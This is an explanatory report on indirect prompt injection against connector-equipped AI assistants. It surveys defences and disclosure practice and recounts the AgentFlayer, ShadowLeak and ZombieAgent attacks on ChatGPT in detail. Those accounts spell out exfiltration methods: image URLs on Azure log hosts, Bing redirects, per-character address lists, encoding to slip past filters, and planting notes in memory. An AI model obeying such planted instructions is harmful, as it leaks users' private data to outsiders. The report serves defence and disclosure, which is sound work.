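# How AI assistants with data connectors are defended against indirect prompt injection, and what vendors fix after a vulnerability report

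## Connectors, planted instructions and vulnerability reports

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Atlassian's Rovo can answer questions using a user's own email, files, calendar and work tickets. They do this through connectors, which let an assistant read from, and sometimes write to, another service such as Gmail, Google Drive or the ticket tracker Jira. Other people wrote much of the content in those services. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in content that the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. For example, anyone who knows an employee's email address can send her a message containing instructions, and the assistant may carry them out with her access rights. One of the harms that researchers report most often is exfiltration, the transfer of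 private data to someone who should not have it.

### From a request to a retrieved email

OpenAI now calls ChatGPT's connectors "apps", a change that Composio's *What are Connectors in ChatGPT and how do you use them?* attributes to the wider range of things they can do. To connect a service, the user chooses it in the settings, signs in to an account with that service and approves a list of permissions, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. The assistant can then access whatever that account can, within the approved permissions and any limits the employer has set.

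When the user asks a question, the model picks one of the connector's actions. Typical actions are search, which finds matching items, and fetch, which retrieves an item's content. OpenAI lets workspace owners switch off individual actions. The connected service sends back text, the assistant's software adds it to the conversation, and the model writes its answer from the whole conversation.

None of this requires the user to be present. Some ChatGPT users can set up a task that starts whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so the sender determines when the assistant runs. The task still pauses at any step that needs approval. Administrators can also have ChatGPT index selected content in advance. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns that restricting an app's direct actions does not necessarily limit what the assistant retrieves from such an index, so an administrator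 may wrongly believe that those restrictions block access to the indexed content.

Approval settings in ChatGPT range from "always ask" to "allow all actions", which OpenAI describes as carrying elevated risk. These settings control when the assistant stops to ask for approval but don't change what it can access.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

A language model receives one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. That sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the retrieved email. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, says the software joins the external text to the user's instruction and gives the model the combination.

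Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the input separate so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that there may be no equivalent fix for language models. A database handles commands and data differently, but a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Proposed remedies try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

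Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this complaint into a measurement. Each of their 9,160 test items has a task, some data to perform it on, and a short unrelated question (the probe) whose answer contains a telltale word. In one item the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" turns up in the output, the model has answered the probe. The researchers ran every item twice, once with the probe among the instructions, where the model ought to answer it, and once inside the data, where it ought not. The separation score is then

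$$\text{sep} = \frac{\text{probes answered in the instructions but not in the data}}{\text{probes answered in the instructions}}$$

so that 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. No model in the study achieved high separation. Rewording the prompt or retraining the model either helped little or made the model less useful. Those models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 among them, are old by now, and the probes were harmless questions, so the scores are evidence of a missing boundary and not of the odds of a theft from a current product.

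To separate instructions from data, vendors wrap each part of the sequence in role tags, which label it as the user's message, the output of a tool or the model's own reasoning. They train the model to use information from tool output but not to follow instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how the model represents these tags internally. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because only the tag varied, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. When they applied it to a conversation about gardening, the style of a passage outweighed its tag. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent under the correct tags, 83 per cent with every tag removed,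 and 85 per cent with the entire conversation tagged as user text.

In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70 per cent where it measured the most.

Current models do resist crude attempts. In the same study, fake user commands hidden in a web page worked at most 2 per cent of the time on all but one of the models. Ye and colleagues think the models refuse mainly because they were trained on familiar attacks, not because they recognise where the text came from. If they are right, an unfamiliar wording can succeed against a model that rejects every known one, so a good test score against last year's attacks is weak reassurance. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) takes a compatible view of delimiters and role labels, describing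 them as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

The developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its own rules. Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker leaves text where the assistant is likely to retrieve it, without interacting with the assistant directly. The attacker can place the text in a web page or shared document and wait for the assistant to retrieve it, or email it to the target. The paper already described an assistant that reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends it on. The planted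 text may be white on a white background, but it doesn't have to be hidden, and Microsoft points out that a plain text file can carry it.

An attacker needs both a source and a sink, two terms from conventional security engineering that OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies to ChatGPT. A source is any place through which an outsider's text can reach the assistant, such as an incoming email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For data theft, this means anything that can carry data out, such as loading an image, opening a URL or writing to a shared calendar.

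*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Untrusted content enters through a source, and data leaves through a sink. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, but a mail assistant has to keep the first two, because it must read an inbox that holds private data and accepts messages from strangers. The remaining option is to restrict the sink. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which the problem became known between April 2023 and June 2025, and observes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by restricting how data could leave.

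An attacker can get data out of an assistant in many ways, some of them not obvious. Microsoft describes an attack in which the assistant outputs an image whose address points to the attacker's server and has the stolen text encoded in it. When the user's browser requests the image, it sends the text to the attacker. This attack is called zero-click because the victim only has to use the assistant normally. A link with the same kind of address makes a one-click attack. An assistant with tools can also write the data somewhere public, such as an open code repository. Even if it writes nothing, an attacker who can observe whether it called a certain tool learns one bit from each call or absence of a call. Ordinary features can also send data out. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may use information from connected apps when it forms web searches, though some connected sources restrict this.

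### One email and four places to stop it

Suppose an employee of a building firm asks her AI assistant to summarise the day's email. One of the twenty messages is from a stranger and looks like a routine note about a tender, but it contains instructions for the assistant to find the price in the firm's own bid and open a web address with that price in it. The assistant can open URLs because staff often ask it to check web pages.

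1. The connector fetches the twenty messages, and the stranger's text enters the model's context beside the employee's request.
2. The model treats the passage as part of its task.
3. The assistant searches her files and finds the bid.
4. The assistant opens the address. The stranger's server logs the request, price included, and the employee receives a normal summary.

A defence can stop the attack at the incoming text, the model's decision, the access to data or the outgoing request.

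At the first step, vendors use injection classifiers, separate models that try to recognise malicious instructions in incoming text before the assistant acts on them. Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known attack techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. OpenAI doubts that such filters usually catch a fully developed attack. Attackers have moved from blunt commands towards social engineering, using plausible pretexts that also work on people. Spotting such a pretext is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. The stranger's note about the tender might contain nothing that a careful human reader would find odd. Willison objects that a product that claims to stop 95 per cent of attacks fails by the standards of web security. A sender who tries twenty independent variants against such a filter has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at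 least one through.

Vendors train models to ignore or refuse instructions that arrive in retrieved material. OpenAI reports that this stops most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT. Microsoft also uses Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it. The text is marked with random delimiters, with a special character between all the words, or by encoding all of it. Training and marking both make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither rules them out. OpenAI mentions a 2025 email attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of its test runs with the same user request.

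Narrower permissions limit the private data that a successful injection can reach. If the assistant cannot open bids while it summarises mail, it has no bid prices to send. Microsoft 365 customers can use sensitivity labels to control which files Copilot draws on. David C relays a stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is sound, but it severely limits what the assistant can do. An assistant with a stranger's privileges could summarise the stranger's note but could not look up the tender to answer it.

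Two kinds of fix restrict how data can leave the assistant. User confirmation makes the assistant ask the user before it sends data or takes a consequential action. Copilot in Outlook, for instance, drafts a message but leaves the user to send it. Blocking the sink removes or restricts the capability that would send data out, often with an allowlist, which permits certain destinations and blocks all others. OpenAI's Safe Url uses both. It is meant to detect when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, and it then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

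The most ambitious fix is to separate data from instructions by design, so that outside text can inform an answer but cannot determine what action the assistant takes. Developers can attempt this in ordinary software around the model, which controls what text may authorise an action, or in the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model. It rotates the embeddings of data, the lists of numbers that represent each token, so that the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Models with this change scored better on Zverev and colleagues' measure of separation, even without safety training, but a better score does not guarantee that a model will always keep the two apart.

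The most important distinction for judging a repair is Microsoft's between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Classifiers, training and Spotlighting are probabilistic. A block on images from unknown servers is deterministic, and both Microsoft and David C prefer deterministic defences where they are available. But the guarantee covers only what is blocked. If the building firm's assistant can no longer load the stranger's image, it may still open his URL, and the planted text is just as persuasive as before. Microsoft says that it therefore looks for variants of the reported flaw, and it advises customers to assume that injection is inevitable and to design their systems to contain it.

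### What happens to a report

A researcher who gets such a chain to work normally tells the vendor in private and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has long mediated between researchers and vendors. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. For a flaw in an AI assistant, the usual steps are submission, reproduction, triage, fix, retest and publication.

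OpenAI aims to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days (OpenAI, 2025). Its security team then tries to validate the flaw and assess its severity, and may ask the researcher for more information. Both sides keep the details confidential until a fix or "sufficient mitigation" is in place, then agree on a timetable for publication. Under its bug-bounty terms as of July 2024, OpenAI aimed to give permission to publish within 90 days of receiving a report.

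Reported attacks are harder to reproduce than ordinary software bugs because a model does not do the same thing every time. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence, both when an analyst first checks the report and when they retest after a fix. If an attack used to work half the time, a single attempt would fail half the time with no fix at all, and five in a row would fail about 3 per cent of the time. If it used to work one time in twenty, twenty in a row would fail about 36 per cent of the time. A deterministic block is easier to check because the tester can ask for the forbidden request directly and see whether it goes out.

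When triaging reports, Microsoft treats a successful injection as a vulnerability only if the injection has a security consequence, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. Text is given to a model to influence its output, so influence alone is not enough. A researcher who can show private data arriving on a server therefore has a much stronger case than one who can show only that the assistant obeyed a planted sentence.

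### Server-side fixes and CVEs

These assistants run largely on the vendor's own machines, so most repairs are server-side fixes, which the vendor makes there and customers neither install nor can inspect. These fixes can be quick. Neowin's *Microsoft explains how it handles security updates for cloud services* reports that Microsoft deploys a cloud fix once it has tested it, without waiting for the monthly patch day. Server-side fixes also reverse the end of CERT/CC's sequence. When customers have to install a patch, the public must hear of the flaw before deployment is complete, but a vendor that repairs its own servers can finish deployment first and publish afterwards, or leave publication to the researcher. Outsiders can then learn about the fix only from the vendor's description, if there is one, and by trying the attack again.

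A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one software vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations assign the numbers, and many of them are vendors that number flaws in their own products. The practice for cloud services has changed. A 2019 rule allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw if customers or peers had to act, and Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) describes a similar policy. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced CVEs for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act. By then, the CVE rules recommended a number for any flaw that could cause significant harm. SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google Cloud adopted a similar policy, with a tag on the record to show when customers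 do not need to act.

Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI generally does not reserve a CVE for a server-side issue, under its policy of November 2025. This policy is in some tension with the CVE rules, which recommend but do not require a CVE for a serious flaw. The rules also forbid the organisations that assign CVEs from deciding on the type of technology alone, and give cloud services as an example. EchoLeak, a 2025 exfiltration flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a public number, CVE-2025-32711 (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). A comparable flaw on ChatGPT's servers would ordinarily have none, so the lack of a CVE is not evidence that a flaw in ChatGPT was minor.

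Under the current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A new wording that gets past an injection classifier would probably not be assigned a number for that reason alone, but a coding error that lets a request bypass an allowlist probably could be.

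## ChatGPT from AgentFlayer to ZombieAgent: three reports and the fixes that followed

Between August 2025 and January 2026, the security companies Zenity Labs and Radware published three attacks that used ChatGPT's connectors to extract private data: Zenity's AgentFlayer and Radware's ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent. All three sent the data out in requests for web addresses that the attacker could monitor. OpenAI had been restricting such requests since 2023, but each attack exploited a gap in the restrictions in place at the time. Other researchers had told OpenAI about two of those gaps well before Zenity and Radware published.

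### The first check on images

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI in April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak private text through the address of an image. He also reported the same flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which fixed it in May 2023 with a Content-Security-Policy header, a setting that tells the browser which servers a page may load images from. OpenAI had no bug-bounty programme in early 2023 and corresponded with him by email. In his post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he recalls finding "little traction or appetite" for a fix.

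OpenAI's first countermeasure came eight months after the report. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, welcomed it on 21 December but called it a bit weird. The ChatGPT web page now sent each image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe, and fetched the image only if the service classified the address as safe. OpenAI could instead have blocked all images from outside domains.

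Rehberger tested the new check the same morning and published the results in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. A day earlier, he had successfully demonstrated the theft on a consenting volunteer. Now url_safe rejected the address that carried the data. OpenAI did not publish how the service classified addresses, and some results were hard to explain. Rehberger tried a separate image address on his own website for each of the 36 letters and digits, and nine of the images loaded, including the one for "a" but not the one for "d". He used the characters that passed to send "hi" to his own server, one image per letter. This method was slow and conspicuous, and he suggested that OpenAI cap the number of images in a response.

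The web page also had to call url_safe itself to run the check, so any app that didn't make the call, including that month's iPhone app, had no protection. Rehberger recommended moving the check to OpenAI's servers, where it would cover every app. OpenAI instead released macOS and Android apps in 2024 that also lacked the check, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

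By then ChatGPT had a memory, a store of notes about the user that it consults in later conversations. Rehberger's attack used this memory and the unprotected macOS app. A web page planted a note instructing ChatGPT to add everything the user typed, and every reply, to the address of an invisible image. A single encounter with the page started a leak that continued in every new chat. In May 2024 he had reported only the planting of memories, and OpenAI had closed that report as a model safety issue rather than a security one. He reported the whole chain in June, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September. Users had to install this fix, unlike most repairs to these assistants. It stopped the leak through images, but outside documents could still write to ChatGPT's memory, and Radware exploited this a year later.

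### AgentFlayer and the trusted image host

Zenity Labs (2025) publicly disclosed AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on several companies' assistants, at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August 2025. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the attack on ChatGPT, which used the Google Drive connector.

The attacker hides instructions in a document in white one-pixel type and gets the document to the victim. The attacker needs only the victim's email address to share the file, according to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*. A malicious employee could also alter files that colleagues already trust. The victim uploads the document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary. ChatGPT then reads the hidden text, a story about a developer who urgently needs his API keys, the passwords that programs use to access other services. Instead of summarizing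 the document, ChatGPT searches the connected Drive for the keys and writes an image link with the keys in the address.

In this attack, the planted text arrived in the uploaded file, and the connector supplied the private data. Without a connector, an image attack could steal what was in the conversation and in ChatGPT's memory. Connecting Google Drive also exposed whatever the assistant could find there.

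Zenity's first attempt failed at the last step. The image link pointed to an ordinary test server, url_safe rejected the address, and no picture appeared. The researchers then tried Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's online file storage service, and ChatGPT displayed images from it. Azure also lets customers log every request for a stored file, including any text appended to the file's address. Zenity stored a harmless picture there and pointed the image link at it. When the picture loaded, the victim's API keys appeared in Zenity's log.

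According to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, a host is useful for this kind of theft only if the assistant's check accepts it, it takes data in an ordinary web request, and the attacker can see what it received. Azure met all three conditions. Microsoft runs the servers, so the domain looks reputable, but anyone can open an account and read the logs for their own files. An allowlist of domains cannot distinguish Microsoft from its customers, and a host free of malware and fraud can still receive stolen data.

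Rehberger had reported this host to OpenAI in October 2024, along with several other ways around url_safe, and found that it still worked when he wrote about it in 2025. He used it to extract a user's recent chat history, which ChatGPT had begun adding to the text the model reads at the start of each conversation. In the month before he published, he asked OpenAI about the fix several times and received no update.

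Tenable, another security company, bypassed url_safe through a different trusted domain. Its *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) explains that url_safe always accepted addresses on bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to the listed sites, so Tenable could use the Bing link for one of its own pages to get an image from that page past the check. Tenable sent OpenAI the full report on 10 December 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it the same day. Tenable then asked for updates six times up to 4 March 2025. Its timeline records only one response from OpenAI in those months, which was to add another person to the email thread, and the flaw was still open when Tenable published.

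Neither Zenity's write-up nor SecurityWeek's article gives the date Zenity reported AgentFlayer, so it is unknown how long OpenAI took to fix it. SecurityWeek relays Zenity's statement that the ChatGPT weakness had been patched by the time of the Black Hat talk. Rehberger writes that OpenAI tightened url_safe around August 2025 and that this stopped the bypasses he had presented at Black Hat Europe in 2024 and in a later series of posts. He does not mention AgentFlayer, but it depended on an Azure host from his reports, so the same change probably stopped it too. If so, OpenAI closed the Azure route about ten months after first being told of it.

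Rehberger had also noticed that ChatGPT's apps no longer visibly called url_safe, which suggests that OpenAI had moved the check to its servers, as he had recommended in 2023. He had also recommended that OpenAI publish the list of domains that url_safe accepts and let companies shorten it for themselves. With a public list, customers could have seen that it included a file host open to anyone.

### ShadowLeak: a request from OpenAI's own servers

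ShadowLeak worked without the victim's browser, which AgentFlayer had needed to fetch a picture. Radware found it in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode launched in February 2025 that spends five to thirty minutes reading web pages and, if the user allows it, connected accounts, and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test with Gmail and web browsing switched on. The inbox held a genuine message from human resources with an employee's name and address, and a message from the attacker disguised as follow-up work on a restructuring. The user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. Deep Research read both messages, then added the employee's details to a web address belonging to the attacker and opened it.

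This attack differs from AgentFlayer in which computer makes the request. In AgentFlayer, the employee's browser sends the stolen data when it loads an image. That request crosses the company's network, where a web gateway (a filter for outgoing traffic) can log or block it, and security software on the employee's machine may also detect it. Deep Research's browsing tool sends its requests from OpenAI's data centres. The employee's computer exchanges data only with ChatGPT, which the company has approved, so the company's defences can detect only a question going out and a report coming back. The attack also shows nothing on the screen, because there is no image to display.

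OpenAI's image check did not cover this route. Radware observed no restriction comparable to url_safe on the addresses the agent could open, so it could use any server, not just a trusted host that kept logs.

The model itself was harder to get past. Deep Research refused Radware's first emails, which asked outright for the data or claimed that a user had requested the transfer. It also flagged the attacker's web address as suspicious and searched for it instead of opening it. Later versions of the email got the agent to open the address some of the time, but it often left out the personal details. The attack became reliable once the email told the agent to encode the details first, supposedly to protect them. According to Radware, the model encoded them before it passed the request to the browsing tool, so any check at that later stage saw only a meaningless string of characters. Radware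 inferred this from the outside, partly from the model's displayed reasoning. If the explanation is right, a filter that looks for names and addresses in outgoing requests is a weak defence, because an attacker who can get the model to send data can also get it to disguise that data.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, the platform that receives OpenAI's bug-bounty submissions. The next day, Bugcrowd passed the report to OpenAI and Radware added a more reliable version of the attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, six or seven weeks after the report, without telling Radware. On 3 September, 77 days after the report, OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability and marked it as resolved. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that OpenAI had said by early August that the flaw was fixed. Radware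 says it heard nothing at that point, and its account is the better evidence because it was a party to the correspondence. A delay like this keeps researchers from testing a fix, because they do not know it exists.

Radware suggested that companies strip hidden text out of emails before the agent reads them, but thought this much less effective when a persuasive message gets a trusted agent to act against its user. It preferred software that monitors the agent's actions and compares them with the user's request. Radware had a commercial interest in this advice, since it was developing a product for protecting agents and advertised it on the same page. Companies would also find it hard to apply such monitoring to an agent whose actions all take place on OpenAI's servers.

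### Two success rates for one email

Radware claims that the final version of ShadowLeak worked 100 per cent of the time in repeated tests. ShadowLeak is the same 2025 email attack that worked in only half of OpenAI's test runs. OpenAI credits the attack to external researchers without naming them, but the email it quotes matches the one in Radware's appendix almost word for word, and the user's request is the same.

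Chance alone could explain the gap only if Radware ran very few tests. An email that works half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Neither company says how many tests it ran, and OpenAI does not say when it ran its own. OpenAI may have tested a later model or a system that already had some of the new safeguards. Radware also describes the published email as one of several variants that worked, and does not say whether its 100 per cent figure refers to that one. Its researchers had noticed that the restrictions on the browsing tool worked inconsistently, so their email told the agent to keep trying.

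Both figures assume a user who has connected Gmail, allowed web browsing and asked a question that leads the agent to the right messages, so neither measures the risk to an ordinary user. The difference between them hardly matters to an attacker, because the email costs nothing to send. If four employees of a company receive it and make such a request, a rate of one half still yields two leaks on average.

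### The ban on altered addresses

The ShadowLeak email contained a URL with a blank in it and instructions for the agent to fill the blank with the stolen details. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening URLs exactly as it received them, without adding anything even when told to, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*. Radware describes the rule as a response to earlier attacks in general, while Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* links it specifically to ShadowLeak.

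This was a better defence than judging whether an address looks suspicious or a string looks like personal data. For example, the encoding trick no longer works, because an encoded name is still an addition to the address.

But neither the rule nor the way around it was new. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) reports that in spring 2024, ordinary ChatGPT would open an address only if the full address appeared in the prompt. When asked to replace part of an address with the user's age and open it, ChatGPT declined. Schwartzman then supplied a list of complete addresses, one for each age band, and had ChatGPT open the one that matched the user. The requested address revealed the user's age band to the attacker. The user did not even need to have stated their age, because ChatGPT could infer the age band from a remark about graduating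 from high school.

A visit to one of $N$ ready-made addresses tells the attacker

$$\log_2 N$$

bits of information. Eight age bands give three bits, which is very little, but the attacker can make the list longer or repeat the exercise. The rule on altered addresses limits what each address can contain, and leaves the assistant free to choose among addresses. The choice is itself a message.

Schwartzman reported this through Bugcrowd, where the report was deemed not applicable. MITRE, which assigns many CVE numbers, told him it could not issue one for a web application that customers do not control. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency also declined to act, citing OpenAI's terms of use. He published at once. He expected a "cat and mouse game" as long as ChatGPT could open arbitrary addresses, and proposed asking the user to confirm each link or refusing all links when the prompt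 contains pasted text.

In June 2025, Deep Research could append an employee's address to a URL, even though ordinary ChatGPT had refused to do something very similar a year earlier. OpenAI has not explained the difference in any of these accounts. It may have built Deep Research's browsing tool without the older rule, just as it built its macOS app without url_safe. Rehberger sees a lasting risk that a company with a good safeguard will still ship a product whose developers did not know to use it.

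### ZombieAgent and one address per letter

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, 23 days after OpenAI had marked ShadowLeak as resolved. Zvika Babo, one of the ShadowLeak researchers, had extended the ready-made list of web addresses from age bands to the whole alphabet. The attacker's email contained an address for each letter, digit and the space, 37 in all. ChatGPT found the private text in the mailbox, converted it to lower case and opened the matching addresses one after another. Each visit revealed one character, or about 5.2 bits, and the attacker could read the text from the server's log.

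Rehberger had spelled "hi" the same way in December 2023, but url_safe then allowed only about a quarter of his single-character addresses. The 2025 rule allowed all of Babo's because it checked only whether ChatGPT had altered them.

Requests may reach a server out of order, which would scramble the text. Radware dealt with this by supplying separate addresses for each position, so that an "a" in first place had a different address from an "a" in second place. A block of $b$ characters then takes $26b$ addresses for letters and $10b$ for digits, so twenty characters would need 720 addresses. A program can generate this list instantly, and white type can hide it from the person reading the email.

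One remedy Rehberger later proposed was to stop the assistant from opening the same address twice in one session, which would prevent an attacker from reusing a short list of letters. This limit alone would not have stopped Radware's version, because its addresses are numbered by position and never repeat within a block. It would have kept the attacker to the longer list, and a cap on the total number of addresses opened per session would have reduced how much data that list could carry.

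As in ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, with the same consequences for company defences. Radware also got a version to work with images in the user's browser, but found it less reliable and easier to block.

ZombieAgent is a family of attacks that use this one exit. In the simplest, the victim asks ChatGPT for help with Gmail, and ChatGPT comes across the attacker's email in the inbox. In another, the victim gives ChatGPT a file from the attacker. Radware calls this second attack one-click because the victim has to share the file, while Zenity called AgentFlayer zero-click although its victim did the same thing. If zero-click means that the victim only has to use the assistant normally, both attacks qualify, since people routinely ask for summaries of documents others have sent them. The labels in the headlines therefore don't reliably show which attack is more dangerous.

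Another variant spreads between inboxes. The planted instructions make ChatGPT send email addresses from the inbox to the attacker's server, which then emails the same message to each address. Radware (2026) called this worm-like in its press release. Because ChatGPT only leaks the addresses, any fix that blocks the leak also stops the spread.

### Memory first, connectors second

Radware also wanted the theft to continue after the first conversation, as it had in Rehberger's 2024 attack. OpenAI had two defenses against this. Once ChatGPT used a connector in a chat, it could not use its memory in that chat. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's web address contained in instructions planted in memory.

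The first barrier makes sense as protection for ChatGPT's memory. Once ChatGPT has read a stranger's email through a connector, it can no longer access its memory, so the email cannot add anything to it. But the barrier did not stop ChatGPT from reading its memory first and then using a connector.

Babo got his instructions into memory through a file that the user shared directly with ChatGPT. The separation did not apply because a shared file does not pass through a connector. The file planted two notes. In one, Babo told ChatGPT to begin every response by looking up an email from the attacker with a particular subject line and following its instructions. In the other, he told it to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The notes got past the second barrier because neither had to contain a web address. The addresses were in the email, which ChatGPT fetched again each time. An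 attacker could presumably change the instructions later by sending a new email with the same subject line.

Separating memory from connectors in both directions would have broken this chain, but it would also have stopped ChatGPT from using what it knows about a user while working through her mail, which is much of the reason for giving an assistant a memory. A narrower rule would let notes in memory inform an answer but not start a connector. This again requires the model to treat some text only as information, which is difficult to ensure.

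Tampering with ChatGPT's memory can harm a user even if every route for sending data out is blocked. In one demonstration, Radware altered the medical history that ChatGPT had stored about a user, and ChatGPT then gave misleading medical advice. A restriction on web addresses would not have helped, because no data left the account.

### The fix of December 2025

Bugcrowd asked for more details within two hours of Radware's report on 26 September and received them the next day. On 29 September Radware sent an improved version, again claiming a 100 per cent success rate. A day later Bugcrowd confirmed that it had reproduced the attack and forwarded the report to OpenAI. The next entry in Radware's timeline is four weeks later, on 28 October, when Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again after Radware had asked about progress. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report and 77 days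 after Bugcrowd had reproduced the attack. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* dates the general release of connectors, which had been in beta, to December as well. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026.

OpenAI took six or seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and nearly twice as long to fix ZombieAgent, plausibly because ZombieAgent was harder to repair without breaking something useful. A ban on altering addresses hardly affects users, because they seldom want an assistant to rewrite a link, but the next step had to restrict links that people might want to open.

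Radware gives the date of the repair but does not describe it. According to *ZombieAgent*, an article on the Italian technology news site Punto Informatico, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening links in emails unless the user has supplied them directly. The restriction now depends on where an address came from rather than on its form. An attacker can still email a list of 37 addresses, but ChatGPT can no longer choose among them because it may not open any. The drawback is that a user who wants ChatGPT to read a page a colleague recommended by email must now copy the link into the chat.

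Punto Informatico calls the fix temporary and says that it blocks one specific attack, which seems fair based on the article's description. The rule concerns links in emails, while Radware had pointed out that a shared document, a Jira ticket or a Teams message could hold the same list. OpenAI may have covered those as well, but customers can't check. The exception for links that the user supplies also allows more than it seems to. Schwartzman's victim pasted a long piece of code into the chat with the attacker's addresses hidden in it, so the user had literally supplied them all. The description also doesn't mention memory, so a note planted there might survive the fix and be used later if there is another way to send data out.

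OpenAI has since published a more general rule, under which only URLs that are already public load automatically. OpenAI says the rule is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL itself, and that the rule does not guarantee that a page is free of harmful instructions.

### Whether anyone used the attacks

There is no good evidence that criminals used AgentFlayer, ShadowLeak or ZombieAgent against anyone. The write-ups from Zenity and Radware describe demonstrations. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen ShadowLeak exploited in the wild, and Radware had no commercial reason to play down its own discovery. Google, whose Gemini was among Zenity's other targets, told SecurityWeek in August 2025 that attackers rarely used prompt injection in practice, though it had an interest in saying so.

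Two statements suggest that attackers had exploited ZombieAgent, but neither identifies a victim. In Radware's press release of January 2026, Pascal Geenens, its vice president for threat intelligence, describes a "dangerous blind spot that attackers are already exploiting." He is referring to companies' lack of insight into what their AI agents do, and he cites no incident. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that data theft had already occurred before the fix. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated, and the software most likely misreported Radware's demonstrations as real thefts.

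The lack of known victims is more reassuring for AgentFlayer than for the other two. A company that suspects an image attack can search its network logs for requests to unfamiliar Azure accounts. The requests in ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent never crossed the company's network, so its logs would show nothing, and the victim would have seen an ordinary answer. The attacker's server would have a record of the requests, and OpenAI might have one too. In the statement quoted by The Record, OpenAI thanked researchers for testing its systems but did not address whether anyone else had used the flaw.

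## ChatGPT's rule that only public URLs load automatically

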